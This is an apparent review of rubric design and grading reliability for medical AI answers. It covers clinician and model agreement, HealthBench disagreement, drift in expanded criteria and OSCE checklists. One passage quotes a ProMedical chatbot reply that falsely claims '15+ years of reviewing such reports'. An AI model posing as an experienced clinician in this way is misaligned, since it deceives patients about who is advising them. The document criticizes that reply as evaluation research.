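These are good results for a difficult subject, and the models agreed with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. But the clinicians all worked for one company, trained together and received feedback between rounds. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace culture may have raised agreement, and that clinicians elsewhere, without the training, might agree less.

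In the remaining disagreements between two clinicians, the most common split was between the two extremes, "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which made up 63 of 229 cases. The rubric makes such splits more likely because the most serious fault on any aspect determines the rating. Two clinicians can agree about nearly everything in a conversation, differ on one item and give opposite ratings. Clearer definitions might reduce the number of these splits, but a scoring rule that gave less weight to a single fault would do more to reduce their size.

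Giving the clinicians and the models the same text also did not guarantee that they would read it the same way. One item marks a conversation as potentially harmful if the chatbot diagnoses the user with a mental health condition. The clinicians applied it in 27 of 270 ratings (10%), and GPT-4o in 1 of 90 (about 1%). Perhaps the clinicians counted "this sounds like depression" as a diagnosis and the model required something more formal. The overall alpha of 0.81 between GPT-4o and the clinicians' consensus does not show this difference. The four models also missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put at high potential for harm, which matter most.

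Agreement also depended on the answers being graded, so reliability can change when the models under test change, even if the rubric and graders stay the same. GPT-4o's alpha with the consensus was 0.92 on its own conversations and 0.71 on Gemini 3's. The groups were small, and a model may grade its own replies differently. But the clinicians also agreed most on GPT-4o's conversations, and in practice rounds they had seemed less consistent with chatbots that gave longer, more varied replies.

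### How to read an intraclass correlation of 0.8

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents the PDSQI-9, a rubric for AI-written summaries of patients' records. Its nine attributes include "accurate", "thorough" and "synthesized". Nine specialists in medicine, software and data science refined the definitions and scoring instructions over three rounds, and three senior physicians tried out drafts until they all agreed on the wording. Seven other physicians then trained on worked cases and produced 779 evaluations of summaries for 200 patients. The intraclass correlation of their scores was 0.867.

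That figure describes the average score of a group of physicians. A single physician is less reliable, because averaging cancels out some individual error. If R is the reliability of an average over k raters, the reliability of one rater is

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

For R = 0.867, this gives about 0.48 if the average covers seven physicians and 0.57 if it covers five. A hospital that had one physician score each summary could therefore expect much lower reliability than 0.867. Like Kendall's tau, the coefficient also does not change if a rater scores every summary one point too low, though such low scoring would matter if the hospital had set a pass mark.

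The choice of summaries probably raised the reliability coefficient too. An intraclass correlation rises as the summaries differ more in quality, and Croxford and colleagues deliberately created a wide range of quality by telling some models to leave things out or make things up. Suppose disagreement between raters contributes a variance of 0.5. If the summaries' true quality has a variance of 3, the correlation is 3/3.5, or 0.86. If all the summaries come from good models and the variance in quality falls to 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.50 with the same definitions and raters. Developers usually want to compare good models, so a coefficient from a mixed set may overstate the rubric's reliability for that purpose.

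In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, the team (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) then tested automated graders on 40 of the summaries, giving the models the same notes and rubric that the physicians had used. The best grader, OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians. This figure compares the median of seven runs of the model with the median of seven physicians, so it again measures agreement between two panels, not between two individual graders. Krippendorff's alpha for the same model was 0.677.

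The experiment is more useful as a comparison of graders using the same rubric. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, had a coefficient of 0.332 before extra training and 0.560 after it. For one summary, the physicians' median score for "synthesized" was 2. o3-mini also gave it 2, with the explanation that the summary listed loosely grouped facts without setting priorities for an emergency physician. GPT-4o gave it 5, citing good grouping of medical themes. Both models had the same definition, under which a synthesized summary reflects an understanding of the patient's condition and the ability to develop a plan of care. A capable grader can make up for a loose definition, so a high coefficient with one grader is weak evidence that the definition is clear.

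### Physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics can offer only limited help. They analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on answers in HealthBench. Each case combined a conversation, a model's answer and one of 34 criteria, and at least two physicians judged it. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in physicians' verdicts into components. The criterion accounted for 15.8% and the physician for 2.4%, which means that few physicians were generally strict or lenient. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8%. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed on a case, depending on the statistical model. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone "will not move the ceiling" on agreement.

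The measurements are useful, but the conclusion does not follow from them. The 3.6% to 6.9% measures how much the criteria differ in the disagreement they produce, not how much disagreement their wording causes. If all 34 criteria were equally vague, physicians might split on 22.5% of the answers for each one, always because the wording left a borderline answer unsettled. The criterion would then explain 0% of the variance in disagreement, even though better wording could remove all the disagreement.

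The share stays small even when criteria differ a good deal. Suppose half of them produce splits on 15% of answers and the other half on 30%. The average is 22.5%, and each half lies 7.5 points from it. Whether a case splits is a yes-or-no outcome, so its total variance is 0.225 × 0.775, or about 0.174. The criterion's share is

0.075² / 0.174 ≈ 3.2%

One group of criteria produces twice as many splits as the other, but the criterion explains only about 3% of the variance. This is close to the lower figure that Borgohain and Mariathas report.

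No explanation could account for close to 100% of the variance in disagreement either. Suppose 45% of cases are borderline, so that each physician is as likely to pass the answer as to fail it, and the rest are clear. Two physicians will split on half of the borderline cases, which again makes 22.5% overall. A perfect list of the borderline cases would explain only about 35% of the variance, because chance determines whether two physicians split on a particular borderline case. The gap in explaining HealthBench's disagreement is therefore smaller than a comparison with 100% would suggest.

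In the constructed chest-pain case, physicians would probably agree that "call an ambulance now" passes and that "rest for a few days" fails, but they would split on "call an ambulance if it gets worse". In a variance analysis, the split would appear to come from the case, since the same criterion caused no trouble with the other two answers. A definition that said whether conditional advice counts would still prevent it. Borgohain and Mariathas offer a similar explanation for the large remainder, suggesting that an answer can be subtly ambiguous with respect to a criterion in a way that neither would reveal separately. If they are right, this is the kind of ambiguity that definitions and borderline examples are meant to remove.

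Two more of their results fit this account. Physicians disagreed far more often about answers of middling quality than about clearly good ones, although this is partly automatic because the same verdicts determine both quality and disagreement. When the researchers allowed for each physician reading each criterion in their own consistent way, the criterion's share of the variance in verdicts fell by half. That would attribute roughly 8% of the variance to personal readings of particular criteria, about three times as much as to general strictness. The stroke raters, who were consistent with themselves but not with each other, seem to have had the same problem.

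Missing information is an even clearer example of why a share of variance is a poor guide to what could change. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous and on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, which gives the odds ratio of 2.55 reported earlier. The uncertainty tags explain only about 3% of the variance, but if filling the gaps brought the higher rate down to the lower one, about 31% of all splits in this part of the data would disappear. This assumes that the gaps cause the splits, and the figure of 2.55 covers more than missing context. Under a separate set of tags for missing context alone, physicians split on 35.3% of cases that lacked it and 25.8% of cases that had enough, an odds ratio of 1.56. Better case descriptions could supply some of the missing facts. A definition could handle others by specifying, for example, that advice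 covering both a first episode and known angina passes.

Definitions may still achieve less than these calculations allow. Some disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time, and no definition would fully eliminate that inconsistency. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement it explains. Longer criteria did not produce significantly fewer splits than shorter ones. Criteria with more evaluative language, which calls for a judgment about what an answer should do, produced somewhat more splits, but with only 34 criteria the pattern is hard to separate from differences in subject.

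Borgohain and Mariathas did not reword any criteria, so their analysis cannot show what effect rewording would have. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning physicians to the brief or expanded criteria and comparing how often they disagree. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the disagreement rate from 22.5% to 17.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,000 independent cases for each version. With two physicians per case, that is about 4,000 verdicts, less than a fifteenth of the number HealthBench has already collected.

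## How an expansion changes what the expert meant

Graders can agree closely on an expanded criterion and still pass different answers than the expert would. This difference is called drift from expert intent, or drift. Comparing the answers the expert would pass with those that pass under the written definition measures it.

### Wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers

An answer is wrongly failed if the expert would pass it but the definition excludes it. It is wrongly passed if it satisfies the definition but the expert would fail it. Suppose 100 models reply to the 58-year-old with chest tightness. The physician would pass 50 of the replies, and 50 also pass under the expanded definition, but only 40 are the same replies. The definition has wrongly failed 10 and wrongly passed 10:

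mismatch = (wrongly failed + wrongly passed) / all answers = (10 + 10) / 100 = 0.20

The pass rate is 50% in both cases, so average scores would not reveal a problem. Finding one requires comparing the verdicts answer by answer.

A brief criterion also produces a mismatch, because the grader has to guess what it leaves out. If graders working from the seven words alone got 25 of the 100 replies wrong, an expansion that reduces this to 20 is an improvement. But graders who are guessing make at least partly different mistakes, so a majority vote can cancel some of them. A mistake in the definition affects every grader who follows it, so adding graders does not correct it.

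Graders can also misapply a sound definition. If "see a doctor today" fails under the definition but a grader passes it, the grader needs correcting rather than the definition. The definition has drifted from what the expert meant only if someone who follows it carefully would still reach the wrong verdict.

The size of the mismatch also depends on the answers being graded. A definition that wrongly passes "see a doctor today" causes no scoring errors while every model recommends an ambulance, but it causes many once a new model starts recommending same-day appointments.

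### Five forms of drift

Suppose the physician means that the reply must instruct the user to get emergency care now, in words plain enough for a frightened person to act on. Each expansion below departs from that in a different way:

| Form of drift | Expanded wording | Reply with the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | "Emergency care" means an ambulance. | "Have someone drive you to the emergency department now": wrongly failed |
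| Widening | "Emergency care" means seeing a doctor in person the same day. | "See a doctor today": wrongly passed |
| Replacing a judgment with a countable sign | The answer contains the word "ambulance" or the phrase "emergency department". | "You don't need an ambulance": wrongly passed. "Go to the nearest hospital right now": wrongly failed |
| Choosing one of two readings | "Tells" includes instructions that depend on a condition. | "Call an ambulance if it gets worse": wrongly passed |
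| Adding a requirement | The answer must also say that this could be a heart attack. | "Call an ambulance now": wrongly failed |

If an expansion narrows the expert's criterion or adds requirements, fewer answers can pass, so the only new mistake the grader can make is to fail good answers. If it widens the criterion, the only new mistake is to pass bad ones. Replacing the criterion with a countable sign can cause both mistakes, and because they can offset each other, this is the hardest change to notice from a change in scores.

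Countable signs are tempting because graders easily agree on them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which relying on such a sign also led to the wrong resolution of an ambiguity. The paper's tool, EvalGen, has GPT-4 propose criteria for judging a language model's outputs and write several candidate checks for each. The user marks some outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks. Nine developers tried it on a task of extracting names from 100 tweets.

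All nine developers had a criterion against hashtags in the extracted names. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model should not extract Nike at all. Another wanted Nike extracted, but without the symbol. Both received the same check, code that looked for the "#" character. An output of "Nike" passes that check, which is what the second developer wanted but not the first. An expert's verdicts can select the right definition only if somebody has written it, so grading more outputs could not help the first developer, because all the candidate checks had the same fault.

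Expansions often turn details of a good answer into requirements. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system for generating and refining rubrics, reports an experiment in which one model compared a response with an expert's reference answer and listed the response's flaws. A second model call turned each flaw the rubric did not cover into a new criterion. These criteria tended to require details specific to the reference answer, which risked penalizing valid alternatives. In the chest-pain case, a physician's own reply might suggest unlocking the front door for the ambulance crew. That is sensible advice, but a criterion requiring it would fail many replies the physician would pass.

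ProMedical's expansion prompt includes no reference answer, but its "MUST explicitly mention" pattern makes it easy to turn an example into a requirement, much as the grader did with the KIRAN hotline. Several additions to one criterion also combine into an "all of" rule, which causes the same losses as other such rules. According to *Agreement Without Alignment*, ResearchRubrics reported worse results when a model augmented the criteria.

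A "broadened" criterion can be stricter than the original. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a model learned rubrics from experts' inline comments and then refined them. One refinement "broadened" a criterion about citations for systems and studies to cover frameworks as well. The criterion now applies to more of the text, so fewer answers satisfy it. In the terms used here, this is an added requirement, not a widening. A language model compared the learned rubrics with reference rubrics in six fields. Refinement mainly helped the learned rubrics cover more of the reference criteria, but in some fields it also increased the number of excessive or inappropriate criteria. Overall agreement with the reference rubrics rose in four of the six fields. Whether an addition is drift depends on whether the expert would fail an answer for lacking it, which can't be determined by comparing the text of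 two rubrics.

### ProMedical's doctor-persona criterion

Explicit wording can contradict physicians' judgment. For example, ProMedical's reviewers corrected a criterion because it penalized an answer for disclosing that it came from an AI. The user's message begins "If you are a doctor" and asks for answers based on the patient's description. The patient is the user's 83-year-old aunt, who survived breast cancer more than 20 years ago and has just been diagnosed with liver cancer of unknown stage. She has lost seven pounds in two weeks. The user wants to know what to expect from the coming oncology appointment, whether chemotherapy is an option, and whether the family should prepare for a short life expectancy.

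The reply opens with "While I am an AI and not a medical doctor" and an offer of information. It is sympathetic and describes the first oncology visit as a time to gather facts and plan.

A model had generated a safety criterion for this question called "Incorrect Persona". It required the response to be written explicitly as a physician, and counted identifying as an AI as a break from the requested role of doctor. The reply therefore received a veto, the most severe penalty in ProMedical's scoring, for a statement that many physicians would want it to include.

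The expert reviewer called the veto unreasonable, arguing that a responsible answer can adopt a doctor's tone without denying that it comes from an AI, and that a disclaimer is a safety requirement, not a failure. The experts then separated safety from tone, which the draft had joined, and the reply passed. Under a new safety criterion on impersonation risk, an answer is safe if it makes clear that it comes from an AI or says that it cannot give a diagnosis. A separate instruction-following criterion requires the professional, authoritative and compassionate tone of a senior oncologist, with or without a disclaimer.

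The phrase "If you are a doctor" can set a condition on who should answer, or it can be an instruction to the model to play a role. In the draft, it became a role-play instruction, with an added rule against disclosure while playing the role. The resulting criterion would fail honest replies and could also reward dishonest ones, since a reply that falsely claimed to come from a physician would satisfy it.

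ProMedical has an example of such a claim in a different case, where a man whose wife had lost an earlier pregnancy to a severe structural abnormality asks about a prenatal blood test. One reply interprets the result correctly and with great warmth, but refers to "15+ years of reviewing such reports". It receives a veto under a criterion also called "Incorrect Persona", this time because it poses as an experienced clinician. The same label therefore covers opposite faults, and a grader or reviewer who relied on it would get one of the two cases wrong.

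The corrected wording may also misstate what the experts meant. The reviewer objected to penalizing a disclaimer, but the new safety criterion describes a safe answer as one that *contains* a disclaimer, so a strict grader might veto a reply that gives good advice without one. The experts may have wanted that, since the reviewer did call disclaimers a requirement. If they only meant to allow disclaimers, the correction has changed their meaning. Asking them to score a reply with no disclaimer and no claim to be a doctor would settle the question.

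This case doesn't show how often expansion causes drift, because the faulty criterion was generated from the user's question, not expanded from a physician's brief version, and Geng and colleagues chose the case to illustrate a successful repair. It does show how such a fault comes to light. "Must speak as a physician" might look reasonable to someone checking a list of criteria, but it is plainly wrong when seen next to a careful reply that was rejected because of it.

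### Whether ProMedical's grader was too strict or too lenient

Geng and colleagues also analysed the mistakes that GPT-4.1 made as a grader before experts corrected its verdicts. They sorted the mistakes into two types:

| Type of mistake | Share of all mistakes | Main sources, as a share of all mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| False positive: a compliant answer flagged as a violation | 64% | Overly permissive criteria for medical risk information (23%); ambiguous standards for whether the opening sentence responds to the question (19%) |
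| False negative: a real violation missed | 34% | Misreading of specialized medical definitions (17%); inconsistent handling of disclaimers (10%) |

Mistakes attributed to permissive or ambiguous standards make up 42% of the total, which suggests that the wording of criteria matters a good deal. However, the analysis does not separate drift from grader error. A compliant answer may be flagged because the grader misapplied a good criterion or because the criterion itself was bad.

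A bigger problem is that the paper's conclusion about the direction of the errors does not fit its own definition of a false positive. It defines a false positive as a good answer that the grader flags, so a grader whose mistakes are mostly false positives looks too strict. Yet Geng and colleagues conclude that the grader was miscalibrated "toward leniency in safety-sensitive contexts". The leading cause they give, overly permissive criteria, does not fit the definition either, because such criteria should cause a grader to miss violations, not flag compliant answers.

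The inverted labels on ProMedical's safety criteria may explain the confusion over "false positive". A grader that wrongly returns "adheres" is too lenient on an ordinary criterion but too strict on a safety criterion, where "adheres" means that the answer committed the fault. If the team counted every mistaken "adheres" as a false positive, the 64% would mix lenient and strict errors. The team does use the term as defined in the persona case, where it labels the unreasonable veto a false positive.

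The conclusion could also be partly right for a reason the paper does not give. The share of mistakes that were false alarms or missed violations doesn't show how often the grader got each kind of answer wrong. Suppose the grader made 1,000 verdicts, 900 on compliant answers and 100 on violations, and got 50 wrong. If 64% of the mistakes were false alarms, that would be 32 mistakes, or 3.6% of the compliant answers. If 34% were missed violations, that would be 17 mistakes, or 17% of the violations. This grader would raise more false alarms than it missed violations, but it would be much more likely to misjudge a violation than a compliant answer. The paper does not report the counts needed to calculate the actual error rates.

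Knowing whether a grader is too lenient or too strict matters because the two faults need opposite fixes. A team that believes its grader is too lenient will tighten the criteria. If the grader is actually too strict, the tighter criteria will fail even more good answers.

### Checklists in clinical examinations

Medical schools faced a version of this problem long before language models. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move through timed stations, often with actors playing the patients. An examiner can score each station with a checklist of specific actions, such as asking when the symptoms started, or with a global rating, which is an overall judgment of the performance. The checklist is more explicit and leaves less to the examiner's expertise.

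Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with global ratings on 53 surgical residents with one to six years of training. The residents performed simulated operations at eight stations, with two surgeons marking at each station. One surgeon completed a checklist and then a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating. Reliability across stations was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for the global ratings that followed a checklist and 0.85 for those given alone. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%. The surgeons' overall judgment therefore contained information about skill that the checklist scores did not. Completing a checklist first did not make the global ratings significantly better.

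A year later, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) made the stronger claim in their title, *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. In *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, Chumley (2008) explains that experts reach a diagnosis in fewer steps than novices, so they leave more boxes unticked. An examiner who follows the list can then give an expert a lower score for being efficient. The same could happen to a reply that goes straight to "Call an ambulance now" if an expanded criterion also expects questions about sweating, nausea and family history.

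Checklists can also credit the wrong thing. In Chumley's example, two students ask a patient with a headache about nausea and changes in vision. One asks because an earlier answer suggested migraine, while the other asks every patient the same questions. Both get the same credit, though a physician watching them would see a large difference in skill. Chumley attributes part of this problem to how committees write checklists. Experts vary widely in what they would do with a particular patient, so the list ends up with only the items everyone agrees on. An expansion written to maximize agreement could lose the same kind of content.

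Later evidence is more favourable to checklists. Wood and Pugh (2019) point out that the claim about expertise rests mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. At 13 stations, checklist scores and global ratings rose equally with training. Only one station showed the predicted pattern, in which ratings rose but checklist scores did not. This test was much broader, but it covered only residents, and fourth-year residents may not yet take the shortcuts that Chumley describes in experts.

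The choice of items also seems to matter. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) cite earlier research on physical examinations in which lists of items that distinguish between competing diagnoses gave more generalizable scores than lists meant to be exhaustive. This suggests that an expanded rubric should include the few details that would change a physician's verdict rather than everything a good answer might contain.

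These studies do not support asking an automated grader for an overall impression. Their global ratings came from experienced doctors, who supplied the judgment that the checklist lacked. There is no comparable reason to treat a language model's impression as the judgment of the physician who wrote the criterion. The studies do give a reason to suspect the rubric when an excellent answer gets a low score.

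### When the expert's criterion is faulty

All this assumes the expert's intent is worth preserving. Experts can write bad criteria, and a model that changes one may improve it.

Some evidence supports this objection. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) had three experts annotate 85 rubrics from five sources, and from this developed a list of eight ways rubrics fail. One of the eight, "misaligned or rigid", covers rubrics that grade the wrong thing or impose strict requirements that the task does not call for. An invented example is a rubric that awards points for academic citations in a haiku about winter. The experts found this fault in 63.2% of human-written rubrics and 20.0% of model-generated ones.

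The difference is large, but the samples were probably small. The percentages that Qi and colleagues report are consistent with 19 human-written rubrics and 30 generated ones. If those were the totals, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 41% to 81% for the human-written group and from about 10% to 37% for the generated group. The human-written rubrics covered instruction following and research reports, so the figure may not hold for physicians' rubrics. Annotators also agreed less about this fault than about any other, matching on 80% of pairwise comparisons, because they differed on how strict is too strict.

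The generated rubrics were also more likely to use subjective terms without any anchor (86.7%, against 52.6% of the human-written ones) and to bundle several requirements into one item (60.0%, against 26.3%). Their vagueness may partly explain their advantage on rigidity, since a rubric that asks only for a "clear and comprehensive" answer is unlikely to be judged too strict. An expansion prompt tells the model to replace such terms with explicit boundaries, which gives it much more opportunity to be rigid, so the 20.0% figure gives little assurance about expanded rubrics. Qi and colleagues list penalizing reasonable caveats and safety practices as a sign of rigidity, and ProMedical's model-written persona criterion did this.

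The objection still has force. *RIFT* measures how well a rubric fits the task, and a criterion can match a physician's intent exactly and still fit the task badly. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, an article in the *BMJ*, notes that doctors who write checklists often disagree about which items to include and how to weight them. Tradition, training site and specialty influence their views, especially about physical examinations. An expansion might well be right to depart from one physician's habit.

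But an expansion prompt like ProMedical's gives the model no way to distinguish a faulty criterion from a strict one. If a physician requires the word "now" because delay kills heart muscle, the model may loosen that requirement for the same reason it would loosen a pointless one. When the model finds a real fault, it should report the fault to the physician, who can then accept or reject the change.

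*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which audits medical reasoning over patients' records, uses five automated graders that each score every case three times against the full rubric. An independent expert audit had also flagged the criteria they disagreed on most as under-specified. One depended on an unstated time window for scaling back antibiotics, and another on which era's heart-failure treatment applied. Both went back to experts for revision.

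### When the expert's intent changes

A second objection is that the expert may have no settled intent for the expansion to drift from. Shankar and colleagues watched their nine developers change their criteria as they graded. Two began by requiring every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how many outputs broke the rule, both wanted to require this of only most of the names. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Even the developer who wanted no names taken from hashtags could state that reading only after grading several outputs.

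Shankar and colleagues use "criteria drift" to mean nearly the opposite of the drift described above. In their study, people changed their own criteria after seeing real outputs, which is better called revision. When an expansion drifts, the text changes without the expert having decided anything.

A reply might say "Call an ambulance if it gets worse". If the physician would fail it and the expanded criterion passes it, the definition has drifted. If the physician sees the reply, thinks about patients who already have a plan for their angina and decides to accept conditional advice, that is a revision, and the definition should change to match. Revision can also create a mismatch without anyone editing the rubric, since a definition that matched the physician's judgment in March may be out of date by June, after the physician has read a few hundred new replies.

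The study was small, and it used software developers instead of physicians, with one short session each. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the developers were adapting to the outputs they saw. Teachers do something similar when they update a marking scheme after discovering a common error. If Shankar and colleagues are right, no expansion written before grading can be final, however carefully the expert has approved it.

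Revisions are not always improvements, though. The two developers relaxed "all" to "most" because so many outputs failed the stricter rule. That may be a sensible compromise for extracting names from tweets, but a physician who relaxed "seek emergency care now" because most models recommended a same-day appointment would be basing the standard on the models being graded. An expert's recorded grades also may not reflect what the expert currently thinks. One developer twice marked an output as bad without believing that it was, in order to stay consistent with earlier grades.

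A rubric team can tell drift from revision by having the physician grade a set of replies before seeing the expanded definition, because a confidently worded definition could influence their judgment. The team then applies the definition to the same replies and shows the physician every mismatch. If the physician stands by the original verdict, the team corrects the definition. If the physician changes it, the team records the reason, updates the definition where necessary and regrades the earlier replies under the new rule.

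## Whether expanded criteria bring graders closer to experts

Clearer criteria should help graders agree with each other, but an expansion is useful only if it also brings their verdicts closer to the experts'. Most studies measure only one of these. Han and Kim measured both in *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), using five automated graders, three datasets and six versions of each rubric.

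### Rewriting the criteria that graders dispute

Han and Kim tested whether a model could use disagreements among graders to find unclear criteria and rewrite them, with no new work from experts. The reasoning was that graders may disagree about a criterion because its wording is unclear. The graders were three Claude models from Anthropic and one small model each from OpenAI and Google. They scored summaries of news articles, answers to health questions from HealthBench, and replies in everyday conversations. All three datasets came with human verdicts, which Han and Kim used only to evaluate the results.

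An editing model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the rubrics for summaries and conversations into separate criteria. HealthBench's 34 criteria stayed as they were, for a total of 75. The five graders then applied the criteria to a fifth of the data, and Han and Kim ranked the criteria by the share of grader pairs that gave different verdicts. For example, if three graders pass an answer and two fail it, six of the ten pairs disagree.

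The editor rewrote the most disputed criteria, up to five for each quality being scored and never more than half of them. It was given the answers the graders had disagreed on, along with their reasons, and was instructed not to add new things to measure. Where the data allowed, Han and Kim attached one or two pairs of examples on which the graders had been unanimous.

They compared this clarified rubric with five other versions. Alpha measures agreement among the graders, and tau and macro F1 measure the panel's agreement with people:

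| Version | Summaries: alpha | Summaries: tau with experts | HealthBench: alpha | HealthBench: macro F1 with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.375 | 0.681 |
| Original, laid out as a list of criteria | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.358 | 0.681 |
| List with the most disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 | 0.362 | 0.659 |
| List with as many other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 | 0.359 | 0.665 |
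| Original reworded once, with no information about disputes | 0.570 | 0.501 | 0.389 | 0.689 |
| Existing published grading prompt | 0.541 | 0.506 | 0.369 | 0.619 |

Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. On the news summaries, the clarified rubric raised alpha by 0.069 over the original (interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting the same number of other criteria had almost no effect on alpha, even though more of those criteria came with examples (16 of 23, against 12 of 23). The graders' disagreements therefore identified the right criteria to rewrite, at least for increasing agreement among graders.

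Expanding the criteria did not detectably change the graders' agreement with the experts. Tau fell by 0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a worthwhile gain is unlikely. On the conversations, alpha rose by 0.027, too little to count as an effect, and agreement with people barely changed.

A Claude model did the editing and three of the five graders were Claude models, so the Claude graders may have agreed more because they interpret its wording similarly. The data give this explanation only limited support. On the summaries, average weighted kappa rose from 0.707 to 0.757 among the three Claude graders, but it rose more, from 0.578 to 0.654, among the three small graders, which came from three different companies.

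The tau figures may understate the effect of clarification on a single grader. They compare the experts with the average of all five graders' scores, and averaging already cancels some individual misreadings, which leaves fewer for clearer wording to fix. The drop of 0.007 also combines two changes. Laying the rubric out as a list lowered tau from 0.501 to 0.480, and rewriting the disputed criteria raised it to 0.494. Rewriting the undisputed criteria raised it further, to 0.516, so these figures still give no reason to think that resolving disputes is what helps graders match experts.

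### Why HealthBench showed so little

On HealthBench, neither measure met the criteria for an effect. Alpha fell by about 0.01 and macro F1 by 0.023. The interval for the F1 drop excluded zero, but the drop was not significant after Han and Kim corrected for nine tests (p = 0.155).

The experiment had little chance of finding an improvement. The editor rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, and these five applied to 120 of the 799 evaluated items, or 15%. If alpha behaved like a simple average, it would have had to rise by about 0.33 on those items to lift the overall figure by 0.05. None of the five criteria had examples, because the development data for each lacked either an answer that every grader passed or one that every grader failed. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether clarifying medical criteria works.

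The largest difference on HealthBench came from the grading prompt, not the wording of the criteria. Macro F1 was 0.062 lower with HealthBench's official prompt than with Han and Kim's simpler instructions, even though the official prompt asks the grader to give an explanation before its verdict. A team that changes the criteria and the surrounding prompt together could easily attribute the effect to the wrong change.

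### The editor's missing information

Han and Kim suggest an explanation for the summary results. When a criterion has two readings, the editor's input shows that graders disagree, but not which reading the human experts held. The editor can therefore choose either reading and still produce a clear criterion.

Suppose 100 models reply to the 58-year-old with chest tightness. Every grader agrees with the physician on 80 of the replies. The other 20 say "call an ambulance if it gets worse", which the physician would fail. The brief criterion doesn't mention conditional advice, so each grader passes ten of the 20, though not all graders pass the same ten. Each grader therefore matches the physician on 90 replies.

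If the editor now writes that conditional advice fails, every grader matches the physician on all 100. If it writes that conditional advice passes, every grader matches on only 80. The graders agree perfectly with each other in both cases. If q is the probability that the editor picks the physician's reading, then

expected matches = 80 + 20q

This is higher than the original 90 only if q is above one half. A capable model may well guess correctly more than half the time about chest pain, where the danger of waiting is widely known. It has less information about how much detail one hospital's physicians expect in a discharge summary.

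Han and Kim did not test this explanation directly, but their recommendation follows from it. They recommend using graders' disagreements to find the unclear criteria, then using some human verdicts or the original annotation instructions to decide what those criteria mean. The tutoring study by He and colleagues supports the same division of labour, since a codebook worked better after experts had labelled the disputed cases. Someone should also check that a dispute is about meaning, because one grader understood HealthBench's criterion C31 and still returned the opposite verdict.

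### When a model adds detail

Han and Kim's editor could only clarify what was already there. An expansion usually adds new material, and the best evidence on the effect of doing so comes from a test on research reports. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria that people had written without help from a model. Three commercial AI research systems answered the questions, and nine expert annotators judged the 303 reports.

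Sharma and colleagues then changed the criteria in two ways. In one version, a model deleted the short lists of examples that the writers had put in brackets. In the other, a model expanded each criterion into a single sentence of about 100 words. The table gives macro F1 between the automated grader and the experts, with pass-or-fail verdicts:

| Reports written by | Examples deleted | Experts' criteria | Expanded by a model |
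|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

The experts' examples raised agreement here by 1.2 to 2.8 points with pass-or-fail verdicts, and by 2.5 to 3.6 points when the grader could also return "partially satisfied". (The paper's text gives the pass-or-fail gain as 3 to 4 points, which is more than its table supports.) Expansion lowered agreement by 19 to 22 points with two verdicts and by 15 to 19 with three, taking it from fairly good to poor.

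Sharma and colleagues took examples away from people who had chosen them, so the gain from examples shows that an expert's own examples carry useful information. It doesn't show that examples invented by a model would help, and the expanded criteria contained many of those. Huynh and colleagues' mixed results on essays are another reason for caution.

The expansion prompt contained instructions to keep all the original information and not to change the meaning or intent of any criterion. It also contained instructions to add definitions, boundary conditions, specific examples and facts that an answer should cover, and to "add any information that may be missing". These instructions conflict, because requiring more facts changes a criterion's meaning. The model evidently did not preserve the expert's intent, despite the instruction to do so.

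Sharma and colleagues attribute the loss to shifts in meaning and emphasis, but they do not report whether the grader became too strict or too lenient. Added requirements would produce such a loss. Suppose an expansion of "tells the user to seek emergency care" also mentions heart attacks, rest and not driving. The grader might then mark a reply that says only "call an ambulance now" as "partially satisfied", which Sharma and colleagues counted as a fail in the pass-or-fail analysis. This would also explain why the loss was larger with two verdicts than with three. The grading prompt did warn that lists of examples were illustrative and not exhaustive, but that warning does not cover requirements written into the criterion itself.

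### How the edits differed

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a model also reworded rubrics in one shot, without seeing any answers or expert verdicts, but agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on all three datasets.

| | Rewriting disputed criteria | One-shot rewrite | Expansion in ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
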